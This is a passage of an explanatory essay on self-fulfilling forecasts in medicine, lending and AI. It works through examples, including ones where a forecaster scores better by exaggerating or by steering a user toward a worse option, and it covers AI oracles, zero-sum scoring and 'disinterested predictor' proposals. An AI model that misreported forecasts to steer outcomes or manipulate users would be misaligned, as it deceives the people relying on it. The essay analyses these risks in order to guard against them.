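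This is reassuring about decisions that rest on several tests. But with so few recoveries, the true rate of false alarms could be nearly one in ten even though the study found none. The study also left out patients whose doctors had withdrawn life support early. On the available tests, those patients looked at least as ill as the ones who did badly, but no one knows what would have happened to them if life support had continued.

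### Retraining on outcomes the model shaped

Researchers usually judge a new coma test by comparing its forecasts with what happened to the patients. If doctors withdrew life support because of an older test, the older test's mistakes count as confirmed poor outcomes, and the new test scores well for repeating them. Mertens and colleagues cite an estimated false positive rate of 7.7% for one established test, which measures the brain's response to nerve stimulation. Hiding the new test's results from the treating doctors would stop it from influencing the deaths that appear to confirm it, but would not remove the older test's mistakes from the record. In one review that Mertens and colleagues cite, only nine of 73 studies reported hiding the results.

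A model can also learn from outcomes that it shaped. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that rules out ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for patients with less than a 10% chance of survival. This might exclude people with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 8% of these patients survive with the machine and 2% without it. The hospital stops offering it to them, survival falls to 2%, and the retrained model forecasts 2%. This is a fixed-point forecast, and it is perfectly calibrated. If better machines would now save 25% of such patients, the hospital won't learn this from its own data, because none of them gets the machine. Retraining has also removed the mismatch between forecast and outcome that might have led somebody to reconsider the rule.

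The error can also grow. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) cites work by Adam and colleagues in which a model's false positive rate rises when people rely too heavily on its predictions and the model is then retrained on the results.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. This resembles the policing correction, but it is harder to apply in a hospital. The police system has a record of how often it sent officers to each district, so the discount can be calculated. A hospital that gives little weight to deaths after withdrawal of life support will learn mostly from patients whom doctors thought worth treating. Those patients may not be representative, as Elmer and colleagues point out about studies that exclude such deaths altogether.

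### A better score and more deaths

A model can score better after deployment because it has harmed patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life. The centre builds a model to predict who will survive six months, and treats only those with better forecasts. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse forecasts, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The centre now gives radiotherapy to patients who don't benefit and withholds it from those who do.

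A common measure of a medical model is the area under the curve (AUC). Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table uses invented numbers for 100 patients with each kind of tumour. The forecasts stay at 60% survival for slow-growing tumours and 40% for fast-growing ones, which was correct when everyone received radiotherapy.

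| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 60 | 60 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.22 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and both scores improve. The model ranks patients better because the policy has widened the gap between the two groups. The Brier score improves because deaths in the second group have become easier to predict.

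van Amsterdam and colleagues work out exactly when this can happen in a simple setting. There are two groups of patients, the mix of patients stays the same, and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. After deployment they treat only the group with the higher predicted probability of the outcome, which may be a good one such as survival or a bad one such as a heart attack. One group's treatment therefore changes and the other's does not. The AUC rises while patients suffer in two situations:

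- Everyone used to receive a treatment, and the model takes it away from patients with a poor forecast who benefited from it.
- Nobody used to receive a treatment, and the model assigns it to high-risk patients whom it harms.

These conditions don't depend on the model's accuracy on past data, so a good validation study doesn't rule out harm. In simulations, some harmful models gained more than 0.1 in AUC, and the harm did not require extreme treatment effects. The results are mathematical, and van Amsterdam and colleagues don't show how common such models are in hospitals. But they note that doctors use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer to avoid overly aggressive treatment of patients with a poor outlook.

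A calibration check would have revealed the problem at the cancer centre, because the model forecast 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% of them survived. But good calibration does not mean that a model has succeeded either. In the same setting, a model that was calibrated on past data stays calibrated after deployment only if using it changes nobody's chance of the outcome, either because each group gets the same treatment as before or because the treatment makes no difference to the group whose care changed.

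van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that such a model is useless for decisions. That goes slightly too far. If the centre had withdrawn radiotherapy only from the patients with slow-growing tumours, survival and calibration would have stayed the same, and those patients would have avoided the side effects. Their theorem also leaves room for a forecaster who allows for her own influence. The road forecaster who publishes 46% every Sunday is calibrated, although 46% would have been far too low when nobody saw the forecasts.

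### Warnings that worked

The same arithmetic can make a helpful model look bad. Suppose a model rates 100 patients high-risk and 100 low-risk, and without treatment 40 of the high-risk patients and 10 of the low-risk patients would have a heart attack. A hospital gives the high-risk group a drug, and their heart attacks fall to 15. The model's AUC drops from 0.70 to about 0.56, and a manager who looks only at the AUC might withdraw a model that has helped prevent 25 heart attacks.

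van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that something like this could bear on a 2021 study by Wong and colleagues, which found that a widely used commercial model was poor at identifying hospital patients who would develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. If staff acted on the alerts and prevented some cases, the alerts would count as false alarms. But they offer this only as a possibility, and the model may simply have been poor.

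The Pittsburgh pneumonia patients are a better documented case, although the forecasters there were doctors. They sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, and asthmatics then died less often than other patients, so in the records the doctors' concern about asthma looks like a false alarm. The concern was justified, judging by the admission practice and the medical reasons to think that asthma is dangerous and intensive care helps. But the records don't show how much of the difference in death rates was due to the care. People with asthma may also notice trouble with their breathing sooner and reach hospital earlier.

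A forecaster who claims that her warning worked should be able to show that somebody acted on it in time, and that the action is effective enough to account for the predicted outcomes that did not occur. If the sepsis alerts prevented cases, for instance, treatment should have followed the alerts, and the number of cases prevented should be plausible given what is known about how well early treatment works.

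A forecaster who says her warning prevented the predicted outcome has stronger evidence if that outcome occurred where the warning failed to arrive. If a technical fault kept the Sunday traffic forecast from drivers on some weekends, and jams formed on about 80% of those, the forecaster would have a good case. Alerts that staff chose to ignore are less useful evidence, since staff may ignore them for the patients who look well. The forecaster should also have stated in advance what she expected if nobody acted, because otherwise anyone whose alarms are always false could use the same defence.

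### Whether trials would expose the errors

A controlled trial could expose these errors, so one might argue that they are not a deep problem. King and Mertens accept that comparing cases with and without the forecasts could reveal the effect. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend trials that randomly assign which caregivers get a model. In the cancer example, such a trial would show more deaths among patients whose caregivers had the model, whatever its AUC.

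King and Mertens reply that users often need a forecast before anyone can run a rigorous experiment. Trials can also be expensive. Gower-Winter and Krempl derive a formula by which a trial needs about 340 cases in each of two groups to detect that a forecast raises the chance of an outcome from 10% to 15%, and about 7,200 in each if the rise is only from 10% to 11%. Even at those sizes, a trial would miss the effect about half the time.

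In the coma case, directly testing a forecast of a poor outcome is ethically difficult because it means keeping patients on life support when the best evidence indicates that they will die or survive in a state they would not have wanted. Mertens and colleagues conclude that good care often requires doctors to act on the forecast, even though they then cannot learn whether it was right. They suggest working with researchers in countries where doctors rarely withdraw life support, but warn that intensive care there may differ in other ways.

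The objection still holds in many cases. Urgency may excuse a police force in the first months of using a system, but hardly after several years, and a large lender or hospital chain sees enough cases to detect fairly small effects. The objection is weakest where the action is irreversible and withholding it would be cruel. Even a perfect trial only compares groups, so it could show that using a coma test increases deaths on average, but not whether Hans would have woken up.

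## How to score a forecaster who can influence the outcome

A software bug or an outdated coma test can mislead a forecaster who is trying to be accurate. But a forecaster whose pay rises with her accuracy score may also have a reason to publish a number she doesn't believe, if publishing it makes the outcome easier to predict. AI forecasters can have the same incentive, because training usually adjusts a model to improve such a score.

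### Why honesty normally pays

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known. It is proper if honest reporting gives the best expected score, provided that the forecast cannot affect the outcome, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The Brier score is strictly proper. If an event has chance *q* and the forecaster reports *p*, her expected score (a loss, so lower is better) is

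*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The term (*p* − *q*)² on the right is the squared error of her report. The other term, *q*(1 − *q*), comes from the uncertainty of the outcome and adds to her expected penalty even if her report is perfect. It is 0.25 for an event with a 50% chance, 0.09 at 10% or 90%, and zero when the outcome is certain. Someone who forecasts rain can't change *q*, so she does best by reporting *p* = *q*.

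A performative forecast changes *q*, the event's chance, which gives the forecaster another way to improve her score. She can push *q* towards 0% or 100%, where uncertainty worsens her score less. Misreporting to do this improves her score if the uncertainty falls by more than the squared error rises.

### Two analysts who do better by exaggerating

Suppose an analyst forecasts whether a start-up will complete a funding round, and some investors act on her forecast. If she reports a probability of *p*, the round's chance of success is 0.42 + 0.3*p*. The fixed-point forecast, which equals the chance it produces, is 0.6.

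| Report | Resulting chance | Squared error | Unavoidable uncertainty | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| 67.5% | 62.25% | 0.003 | 0.235 | 0.238 |
| 80% | 66% | 0.020 | 0.224 | 0.244 |

The best report is 67.5%. It scores only about 1% better than an honest one, but a forecaster who optimises the score can still get that gain. A calibration check would need roughly 340 such start-ups before the gap between 67.5% and 62.25% stood out clearly from chance.

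A more influential analyst can gain much more by misreporting. If the chance of success is 0.3 + 0.5*p*, the honest report is still 60%, but the expected score is now 0.3 − 0.1*p*, which improves as *p* rises. She should therefore report 100%. The round then succeeds only 80% of the time, but her expected score is 0.20, better than the 0.24 she would get by reporting honestly.

For the Brier score, a simple formula gives the size of the misreport. If R(*p*) is the chance that follows report *p*, and R′(*p*) is how much that chance moves per point of change in the report, then the best report, unless it is 0% or 100%, satisfies

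*p* − R(*p*) = R′(*p*) × (*p* − 0.5).

For the less influential analyst, this is 0.3 × 0.175, or 5.25 percentage points. The misreport disappears only if the forecast has no influence at that point or the best report is exactly 50%. The Sunday traffic forecaster has little to gain from misreporting because her fixed point, about 46%, is close to 50%. Her best report is 47%, which leads to jams on about 45% of Sundays.

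A forecaster can also be tempted to understate the favourite's chance. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also considers elections in which a confident forecast leads the favourite's supporters to stay at home. In this model, if a candidate would have an 80% chance without any forecast, the fixed point, where the forecast equals the resulting chance, is about 73%. But the forecaster does best by reporting 68%. More supporters then turn out than at the fixed point, and the candidate's chance is 76%.

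The earlier example of the newspaper and the bank shows how much harm the incentive could do. If the newspaper's AI system is honest, the best score it can expect is 0.09. If it instead announced that a run was certain, the chance of a run would be about 95%, and its expected score would improve to 0.054.

### Whether a different formula would help

Oesterheld and colleagues show that no proper scoring rule, including the Brier score, solves the problem in general. For any strictly proper rule and any fixed point strictly between 0% and 100%, an audience could respond in a way that makes a different report score better. This holds even if the audience dampens the forecast's influence enough to leave only one fixed point. If one draws the audience's response at random from a broad family of smooth curves, the best-scoring report almost never equals the chance it produces, apart from reports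 of 0% or 100%.

With two outcomes and the Brier score, the misreport, meaning the gap between the report and the resulting chance, is at most the forecast's influence multiplied by the report's distance from 50%. If each percentage point of change in the report moves the chance by at most a tenth of a point, the gap can't exceed five points. The less influential analyst's misreport equals this limit. In simulations with five outcomes and 948 randomly generated responses, the average distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities was 0.10, about the distance produced by moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another.

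When there are only two outcomes, a scoring rule can make the gap as small as one likes, provided that its designer knows an upper limit on the forecast's influence. The gap depends on the ratio of what the forecaster gains by making the event more likely to what she loses by misreporting. Rules that rise exponentially with the reported probability keep this ratio small everywhere, but they make the stakes very uneven. To hold the less influential analyst's gap to one percentage point, such a rule has to penalize a small misreport near 67% about 150 times as heavily as the same misreport near 50%. A human expert might stand to earn millions of dollars for accuracy at one probability and a few cents at another, and a model trained on such a rule could be inaccurate wherever the stakes are low. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under any rule with this guarantee, the stakes become exponentially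 more uneven as the permitted gap shrinks. If there are several fixed points, the rule still gives the forecaster a reason to prefer the highest or the lowest.

When a question has three or more possible outcomes, there is some error that no proper scoring rule can rule out for a given degree of influence by the forecaster. When the influence is small, this error shrinks only in proportion to it. So a rule could be made to work for "Will the bank fail?" but not for "Will the bank fail, survive alone or be taken over?"

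### Steering the user to the worse option

Conditional forecasts, which give a separate probability for each action, create a distinct incentive. Boeken and colleagues adapt a 2010 example from Othman and Sandholm. In an invented version, a company will run whichever of two advertising campaigns has the higher forecast chance of success. Campaign A's actual chance is 50% and campaign B's is 25%.

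If the forecaster is honest, the company runs A and her expected Brier score is 0.25. If she reports 20% for A and 25% for B, the company runs B. Her forecast for B is exactly right, so her expected score is 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19. She has halved the company's chance of success, and nobody will discover that she understated A, because the company never runs it.

The forecast for the chosen action can be wrong too. Suppose the company runs B only if the forecaster gives it at least a 40% chance. She can then report 40% for B, which is 15 percentage points too high, and still expect a score of 0.21. In *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction*, Boeken (2026) uses these figures to show that misreporting can improve a forecaster's expected score even when the user can check the forecast.

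Othman and Sandholm proved that the problem affects every symmetric scoring rule, meaning any rule that grades success and failure alike, whichever one the user wants. Under such a rule, a user who always takes the action with the best forecast can't count on getting the best action. Boeken and colleagues proved a related result for a wider range of user behaviour. If a scoring rule gives better scores for some outcomes because they are easier to predict, users can respond to forecasts in ways that make it fail to reward correct ones, even when each action has exactly one correct forecast.

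These results don't rule out rewarding the forecaster for something other than accuracy, changing how the user chooses, correcting the score afterwards, or comparing several forecasters.

### Paying for the user's result

Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed in 2020 that the user pay the forecaster according to how good the outcome is. If the company pays one unit for a successful campaign and nothing for a failure, the forecaster expects 0.5 units from A and 0.25 from B, so she wants the company to choose A.

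But she would earn just as much by reporting 90% for A as by reporting 50%. To fix this, Boeken and colleagues add a small bonus for accuracy. The bonus must be smaller than the difference in expected results between the actions, or she could again earn more by recommending B. For example, the company could add 0.2 × (1 − Brier score) to her pay. She would then earn an expected 0.65 by reporting honestly, about 0.62 by overstating A at 90%, and about 0.41 by steering the company to B.

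The company has to know in advance roughly how far apart the campaigns are, although this is part of what it wants the forecaster to find out. It also has to put a value on every outcome that matters. Hudson (2024) points out in *Joint Scoring Rules* that this is often hard, and that the scheme can fail if an outcome changes what the user values or her ability to report it honestly.

A forecaster whose pay depends on a lender's profit has a reason to help the lender, but no reason to care about borrowers unless the pay formula counts their losses. This way of paying forecasters suits a company choosing its own advertisements better than a public employment service whose goals are disputed.

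### Choosing at random

In the advertising example, the lie works because the company never runs A. Chen and colleagues proposed in 2011 that the user choose partly at random, so that every action has some chance of being taken. They also proposed dividing the forecaster's score by the probability of the action taken, a method called inverse-probability weighting. The user can rarely check a forecast for an unlikely action, but it counts for more when they do, so on average the forecast for every action counts equally.

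Suppose the company runs the campaign with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. If the forecaster is honest, her expected weighted score is

0.9 × (0.25 / 0.9) + 0.1 × (0.1875 / 0.1) = 0.4375.

If she understates A at 20%, the company will usually run B, but the probabilities still cancel in her expected score, which is 0.34 for A plus 0.1875 for B, or about 0.53. Influencing the choice no longer helps her, and the false forecast makes her expected score 0.09 worse.

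The user must be willing to take every action sometimes, including the ones that look worst. An advertiser may accept this, but a hospital can't withdraw life support at random to grade a prognosis. Taking the worse-looking action very rarely reduces the harm but makes the score erratic. If the advertiser runs the worse-looking campaign once in a thousand times, the score for that run is multiplied by a thousand. Hudson notes that training an AI system this way would take enormous amounts of data.

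The user also needs to know the exact probabilities. Software that picks at random can record them, but a loan officer who sometimes overrides the recommended decision can't say how likely she was to do so. Boeken and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone can estimate the weights without bias. The method also doesn't stop the forecast from affecting the outcome in other ways. Depositors who see a forecast of a bank run will react to it whether or not the central bank chose its policy at random.

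### Subtracting the unavoidable uncertainty

A more direct remedy is to subtract *q*(1 − *q*) from the Brier score, leaving only the squared error. Both analysts would then score zero for reporting 60% and worse for reporting anything else, so they would gain nothing by pushing the start-up's chance towards certainty.

The difficulty is that the user doesn't know *q*. If she did, she wouldn't need a forecaster. Boeken and colleagues show that she can still estimate the squared error if she has several comparable cases in which she took the same action. Let *n* be the number of cases, *f* the forecast for them and *s* the share in which the event happened. The estimate is

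(*s* − *f*)² − *s*(1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1).

The second part corrects for luck, which would make *s* differ somewhat from *q* even if the forecast were perfect. For example, if the forecast is 70% and 13 of 26 start-ups succeed, the estimate is 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03. A single estimate can be far off or even negative, but on average it equals the true squared error. An honest report therefore gives the best expected score even with small samples, as long as there are at least two cases for each action taken.

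This works much better for a lender with thousands of loans than for a newspaper writing about one bank. The cases also have to be alike. If a lender pools careful and reckless borrowers, a forecaster who gives every borrower the group's average looks perfect, although a useful forecast would distinguish the careful borrowers from the reckless ones.

The protection also has a gap, because it removes the reward for lying without penalizing it. In the advertising example, the forecaster's squared error is zero whether she is honest and the company runs A, or she understates A and the company runs B. Similarly, the newspaper's AI system could forecast a 10% or a 90% chance of a bank run without affecting its score. Removing the reward for steering may be enough if the forecaster has no other interest in the outcome, but not if she owns shares in a rival bank, for example.

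### Audits

Users can also investigate a forecaster and penalise her for misreporting. Chan models an audit that is more likely to catch larger misreports, so the expected fine grows with the square of the misreport. If the less influential analyst faces an expected fine of 2.6 times the squared misreport, her best report falls from 67.5% to 61%. Larger fines bring it closer to the honest report of 60%, but no finite fine makes it reach 60%, because a small enough exaggeration always raises her score by more than the expected fine.

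Chan proposes to stop paying for accuracy. If the analyst receives a fixed salary and faces an expected fine for misreporting, honesty is her best choice, because the audit no longer has to offset a temptation created by the scoring rule.

This shifts the difficulty to the auditor, who appears to need the true probability to recognise a misreport. Sometimes other evidence is enough. Chan mentions that a court can order a financial institution to produce its documents, which might show that it published 67.5% when its own estimate was 60%. An AI model trained directly on the score may leave no such evidence, because 67.5% may be the only estimate it produced. Chan also says it is unclear how to fine an algorithm. Fining the company that runs it would at least give the company a reason to check how it trained the model.

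### Forecasters who compete

Hudson's remedy is to ask two or more forecasters for conditional forecasts and score each forecaster against the others. With two forecasters, each receives the other's Brier score minus her own, so their scores sum to zero. If the company picks a campaign that is easy to predict, neither gains an advantage, because it is easier for both.

Suppose the company takes the more favourable of the two forecasts for each campaign and then runs the campaign that looks best. If both forecasters understate A at 20%, the company runs B, and they tie. But either could report 50% for A instead. The company would then run A, and the honest forecaster would expect to beat her rival by 0.09. If both overstate B, either can gain by correcting her own forecast, because the company will still run B based on the other forecast. Hudson proves that if the forecasters all know the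 true probabilities, then in every equilibrium, where no forecaster could gain by changing only her own report, the user takes the best action and all the forecasters report honestly about it.

This kind of zero-sum rule is the only kind of symmetric scoring rule that can achieve the result, so a developer is unlikely to find it by accident. A user who wants honest forecasts for several actions can choose at random among the actions she finds acceptable, so the rule doesn't require her to risk taking a terrible one.

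Hudson tested zero-sum scoring in a small simulation with eight actions and eight possible outcomes, and deliberately let training account for the model's influence on a simulated user. Under an ordinary score, the model became very accurate about the action the user took. Its accuracy across all the actions improved at first but then declined, and the user's results stopped improving. Under zero-sum scoring, accuracy and the user's results both kept improving. Zero-sum training also reduced manipulation in a model that had already learned to manipulate.

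The proof depends on the forecasters having the same information. Suppose one of them knows nothing and reports 50% for both campaigns, while the company acts on the average of the two forecasts. If the informed forecaster is honest, the company runs A, and she ties with her rival. If she reports 10% for A and 25% for B, the company runs B, and she beats her rival by about 0.06. Her rival gets the same score whichever campaign the company runs, so she again does best by steering the company towards the one she can predict well. Two copies of the same AI model have similar information, and in the simulation Hudson found that small random differences between two predictions from one model did no harm. But firms with different data, such as competing credit bureaus, fit the proof's assumption less closely.

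### How an AI system could learn to steer

An AI system trained for accuracy won't necessarily exploit its influence. Ordinary training fits a model to past outcomes, which no new forecast can change. As with the Sunday forecasts, repeated refitting would bring the less influential analyst's forecast to its fixed point, the honest 60%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several other learning methods, and prediction markets in which each trader has little weight, also lead to fixed points or close to them. These methods all improve the forecast while treating the current chance of the event as given. If there are several fixed points, they don't optimise the choice between them.

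Hudson lists four ways in which steering could still arise:

- The system searches through possible forecasts and picks the one with the best expected score.
- Developers or markets keep the systems that score best in use.
- A model trained only on historical data behaves differently once its forecasts can affect outcomes.
- Developers build powerful models by some method other than the usual gradual adjustment.

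Selecting systems that score well doesn't require sophisticated AI. Suppose the more influential analyst's firm tests two models on live forecasts, one that reports 60% and one that reports 100%. The second will probably have the better Brier score after forecasting enough start-ups, and the firm will keep it. This can happen without anyone at the firm intending to influence investors or knowing that the model influences them.

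### Grading only the answers nobody reads

AI safety researchers have studied this problem in "oracles", AI systems that only answer questions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes an oracle that chooses its answer as if nobody would ever read it. The paper also describes a "low-bandwidth" oracle, whose answers can carry only a limited amount of information, which restricts how it could manipulate people.

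To build the first kind, developers add a separate mechanism that occasionally hides an answer from the users. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) calls these occasions "erasure events". Only the hidden answers count toward the oracle's score. Answers that people read can still change the world, but the oracle can't raise its score by influencing readers. Its best policy is therefore to predict what will happen if nobody reads the answer.

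On the Sunday roads, such an oracle would forecast an 80% chance of a jam. Jams that drivers then prevented would not count against it, which suits a system meant to warn of risks.

The oracle's answers meet the no-forecast standard, so they can mislead in the same way as the low risk rating for pneumonia patients with asthma. If developers hide one answer in a hundred, they need a hundred questions for each one they can grade, and sometimes the hidden answer will be a warning that people needed. Hiding an answer also achieves little if another forecast gives away the same information, for example because a second copy of the oracle has published it.

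The 2021 paper proposes a variant in which the erasure happens only in the world model the system uses for planning. Users then see every answer, but the answers depend on how well that model represents a world without them, and there are no real unread answers to check the model against.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers train a predictor on a fixed set of data and never reward or select it for what happens after people see its predictions. Later outcomes can enter the data for a future training run, but only as ordinary records of what happened.

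When a predictor's forecasts may change what it predicts, one approach is to treat publication as an intervention. One can ask the predictor for the chance of a bank run if a newspaper publishes 10%, if it publishes 20%, and so on. A separate program then looks for a fixed point, which is a forecast that would still match the predictor's estimate if published. If there are several, the program chooses among them by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as a lower risk of harm. If there is none, it can choose the forecast that comes closest. It can also withhold a forecast if publishing it would raise the predicted risk of a specified harm too far.

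In the newspaper example, a rule that favoured the bank's survival would select the 10% forecast. Somebody still decides which self-fulfilling forecast to release, but they do so through a rule that others can inspect and challenge, which makes it much easier to hold someone accountable. The method is less useful when no forecast is correct. In the pandemic example, the closest forecast is 50%, which is off by 50 percentage points.

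A predictor could steer events even while all its forecasts are accurate. Bengio and colleagues examine this worry with a marker that moves one step left or right at a time. If the published forecast of a step to the right is between 25% and 75%, the actual chance equals the forecast. Every forecast in that range is therefore correct, and a predictor could guide the marker to a chosen place by choosing among them.

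They propose requiring that training treat equally likely futures alike. In this example, left and right are mirror images, so a predictor with the same symmetry can't pull the marker towards a point on the right without pulling it equally towards the matching point on the left. They acknowledge that the symmetry doesn't prevent a pull towards the centre. They also leave open how much protection it gives when there are fewer symmetries. This seems a serious gap for practical forecasting, where outcomes such as a bank's survival and its collapse are not mirror images.

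The proposal is a design with a theoretical argument, not a working system. Bengio and colleagues prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor if such predictors are rare among those with a similar training score and training doesn't make them much more common. They give reasons to expect both conditions to hold but haven't established that dangerous predictors are rare in any specific scenario. The predictor must also learn how people respond to published forecasts, which may be hard if past forecasts were very similar. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small, artificial situations in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the data.

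Even a developer who follows these rules can't control how customers choose between suppliers. Bengio and colleagues forbid choosing between versions of a model by the errors they make after release, but a bank may compare two suppliers of credit forecasts in just that way. If the bank keeps the supplier with the better live record, it may reward the one whose forecasts do more to make borrowers predictable.

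## How to test whether a forecast changed the outcome

A bank that compares default rates between borrowers with good and bad credit forecasts cannot learn from this alone whether the forecasts cause defaults. The bank's supplier bases the forecasts on income, debts and payment history, which also affect who defaults, so borrowers with bad forecasts would default more often even if nobody at the bank had read the forecasts. A wide gap in default rates may mean only that the model is good at separating borrowers by risk.

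*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examines a system that labels pupils as at low, moderate or high risk of not finishing high school on time. Nearly 97% of the low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with fewer than 70% of the high-risk pupils. A better comparison, described below, suggests that the high-risk label may have slightly raised a pupil's chances of graduating on time. It would be naive to conclude from the gap between the two groups that the label lowered those chances by more than 27 percentage points.

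Adjusting for the recorded traits doesn't solve the problem. If the model always gives the same forecast to borrowers with the same traits, there are no similar borrowers with different forecasts to compare. If a human expert made the forecasts, she may have noticed things that the records leave out.

### Assigning forecasts at random

Gower-Winter and Krempl propose using the equivalent of a coin toss to decide, for each case, whether the user receives a forecast that the event will happen or a forecast that it won't. Because the forecast then doesn't depend on the traits of the case, the two groups are alike on average, even in traits that nobody recorded. Once the outcomes are known, the investigator counts how often the event happened in each group and checks whether the difference is larger than chance would usually produce. At the usual 5% threshold, this check gives a false alarm about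 one time in twenty when the forecast has no effect.

Rosenthal and Jacobson did much the same when they told teachers that randomly chosen pupils were about to "bloom". As in their experiment, the test works only if users don't know about the coin toss, because a lender who knows the forecasts are random will ignore them. The test doesn't require a working model, so a developer can run it while still collecting data.

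The Gower-Winter and Krempl formula mentioned earlier, for the number of cases needed in each group, can be written as

*N* = 3.841 × 2*m*(1 − *m*) / (*a* − *b*)²,

where *a* and *b* are the chances of the event under the two forecasts and *m* is their average. The number 3.841 is the value that the test statistic, chi-squared, must exceed at the 5% threshold. If the event happens 10% of the time after one forecast and 20% after the other, *m* is 0.15 and *N* is 3.841 × 0.255 / 0.01, or about 98. If the rates are 10% and 12%, *N* is about 1,880. The difference is a fifth as large, but finding it takes about 19 times as many cases.

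Gower-Winter and Krempl describe *N* as an estimated minimum, but a trial of that size would miss the effect about half the time. The formula assumes that the event happens in each group exactly as often as its true chance implies, which puts the result on the threshold for detection. An ordinary power calculation, in which researchers choose the chance of detecting the effect in advance, gives larger sample sizes.

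| Chances compared | Cases per group, formula (about 50% detection) | For 80% detection | For 90% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 98 | 199 | 266 |
| 10% and 12% | 1,880 | 3,840 | 5,140 |

A planner can therefore take the formula's answer and double it.

### Effects too small to find

However many cases a trial includes, some effects are too small to detect reliably. Gower-Winter and Krempl call these "regions of indistinguishability". With 1,000 cases in each group, a trial has about a 30% chance of detecting that a forecast raises defaults from 10% to 12%. For a lender with a million borrowers, that effect would mean 20,000 more defaults.

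Most of their experiments added simulated effects to public datasets, such as records of loans and tumours. To test real behaviour, they used data from the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN, which had placed some recommended items on the page at random. They treated an item's position, left or right, as the forecast and a click as the outcome. Position made a statistically significant difference in the men's section (*p* = 0.014) but not in the women's (*p* = 0.87). The effect in the men's section was tiny, with a correlation of 0.004 between position and clicks. When they drew repeated samples from the men's data, the test detected the effect in only 52% of samples of 100,000 and 9% of samples of 10,000.

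This shows how many cases it can take to detect a weak effect, but it is limited evidence about forecasts, because a position on a page is the site's use of a forecast rather than a forecast that somebody reads and believes.

A negative result is also hard to interpret. If a "high risk" label spurs some pupils on and discourages as many others, the test's two groups may graduate at the same rate even though the label changed the outcome for many pupils. Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge that their test can't rule out such an effect. They also don't address delay. A lender that randomises mortgage forecasts may have to wait years for most defaults to occur.

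### Holdout groups

An investigator can test a forecast's effect without using false forecasts by giving users the real forecast in some cases and withholding it in others. The cases without the forecast are the holdout group. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran such a trial at a US child protection agency, where teams of social workers have a few minutes to decide whether to investigate a reported family. For a random selection of families, the team could consult a score from 1 to 20, based on the child's predicted risk of entering foster care within two years. The workers could ignore the score, and they consulted it in at least 73% of decisions. Across the trial's 4,681 cases, children had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries if the team had access to the score.

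Using hospital records was a good choice because hospitals record injuries whether or not the agency has investigated the family. The score predicted entry into foster care, which the agency influences, so a change in foster care entries might only have shown that workers trusted the score.

The trial measured the effect of having a score available, not the effect of a higher score. Workers did not investigate high-scoring children more often than they would have without the tool. Grimon and Mills think that the score saved workers from piecing together a family's history and let them concentrate on the new allegation. If so, the forecasts changed outcomes without workers simply following them, and checking only whether workers followed the score would not have revealed this effect.

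Holdout groups can also supply retraining data that the forecasts haven't affected. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. Doctors can give aspirin to women with high risk scores, which prevents some cases. A model retrained on all the women would therefore underestimate the danger of the warning signs. Developers can avoid this by retraining on a holdout group, whose doctors never saw a score. Women who had a score but no aspirin can't replace this group, because their doctors may have had reasons not to treat them.

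The holdout group should be neither too small nor too large. Its members lose the benefit of the forecast, but a model trained on too few of them will serve everyone else badly. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues write the total cost as

*k*₁*n* + *k*₂(*n*)(*N* − *n*),

where *n* of the *N* patients are held out, *k*₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score, and *k*₂(*n*) is the average cost for a patient whose score comes from a model trained on *n* cases.

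In this invented example, a health service has 40,000 patients, and a perfect score would prevent 20 cases of an illness per 1,000 patients. A model trained on 500 holdout patients prevents 16 per 1,000, one trained on 2,000 prevents 19, and one trained on 8,000 prevents 19.75. The table counts the cases that a perfect score for everyone would have prevented.

| Holdout patients | Missed in the holdout group | Missed because the model is imperfect | Total |
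|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 158 | 168 |
| 2,000 | 40 | 38 | 78 |
| 8,000 | 160 | 8 | 168 |

The best size for the holdout group here is about 2,000, or 5% of patients. A service with a hundred times as many patients would need a holdout group only ten times as large, or 0.5% of its patients. A group of 2,000 would also be large enough to measure the forecast's effect. If 10% of patients fall ill without the score and 8% with it, comparing the 2,000 with everyone else has about an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

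### Just above and just below a cut-off

When labels aren't assigned at random, a cut-off can provide a natural experiment, because pupils just above and just below it are nearly identical but get different labels. Economists call a comparison of these two groups a regression discontinuity design.

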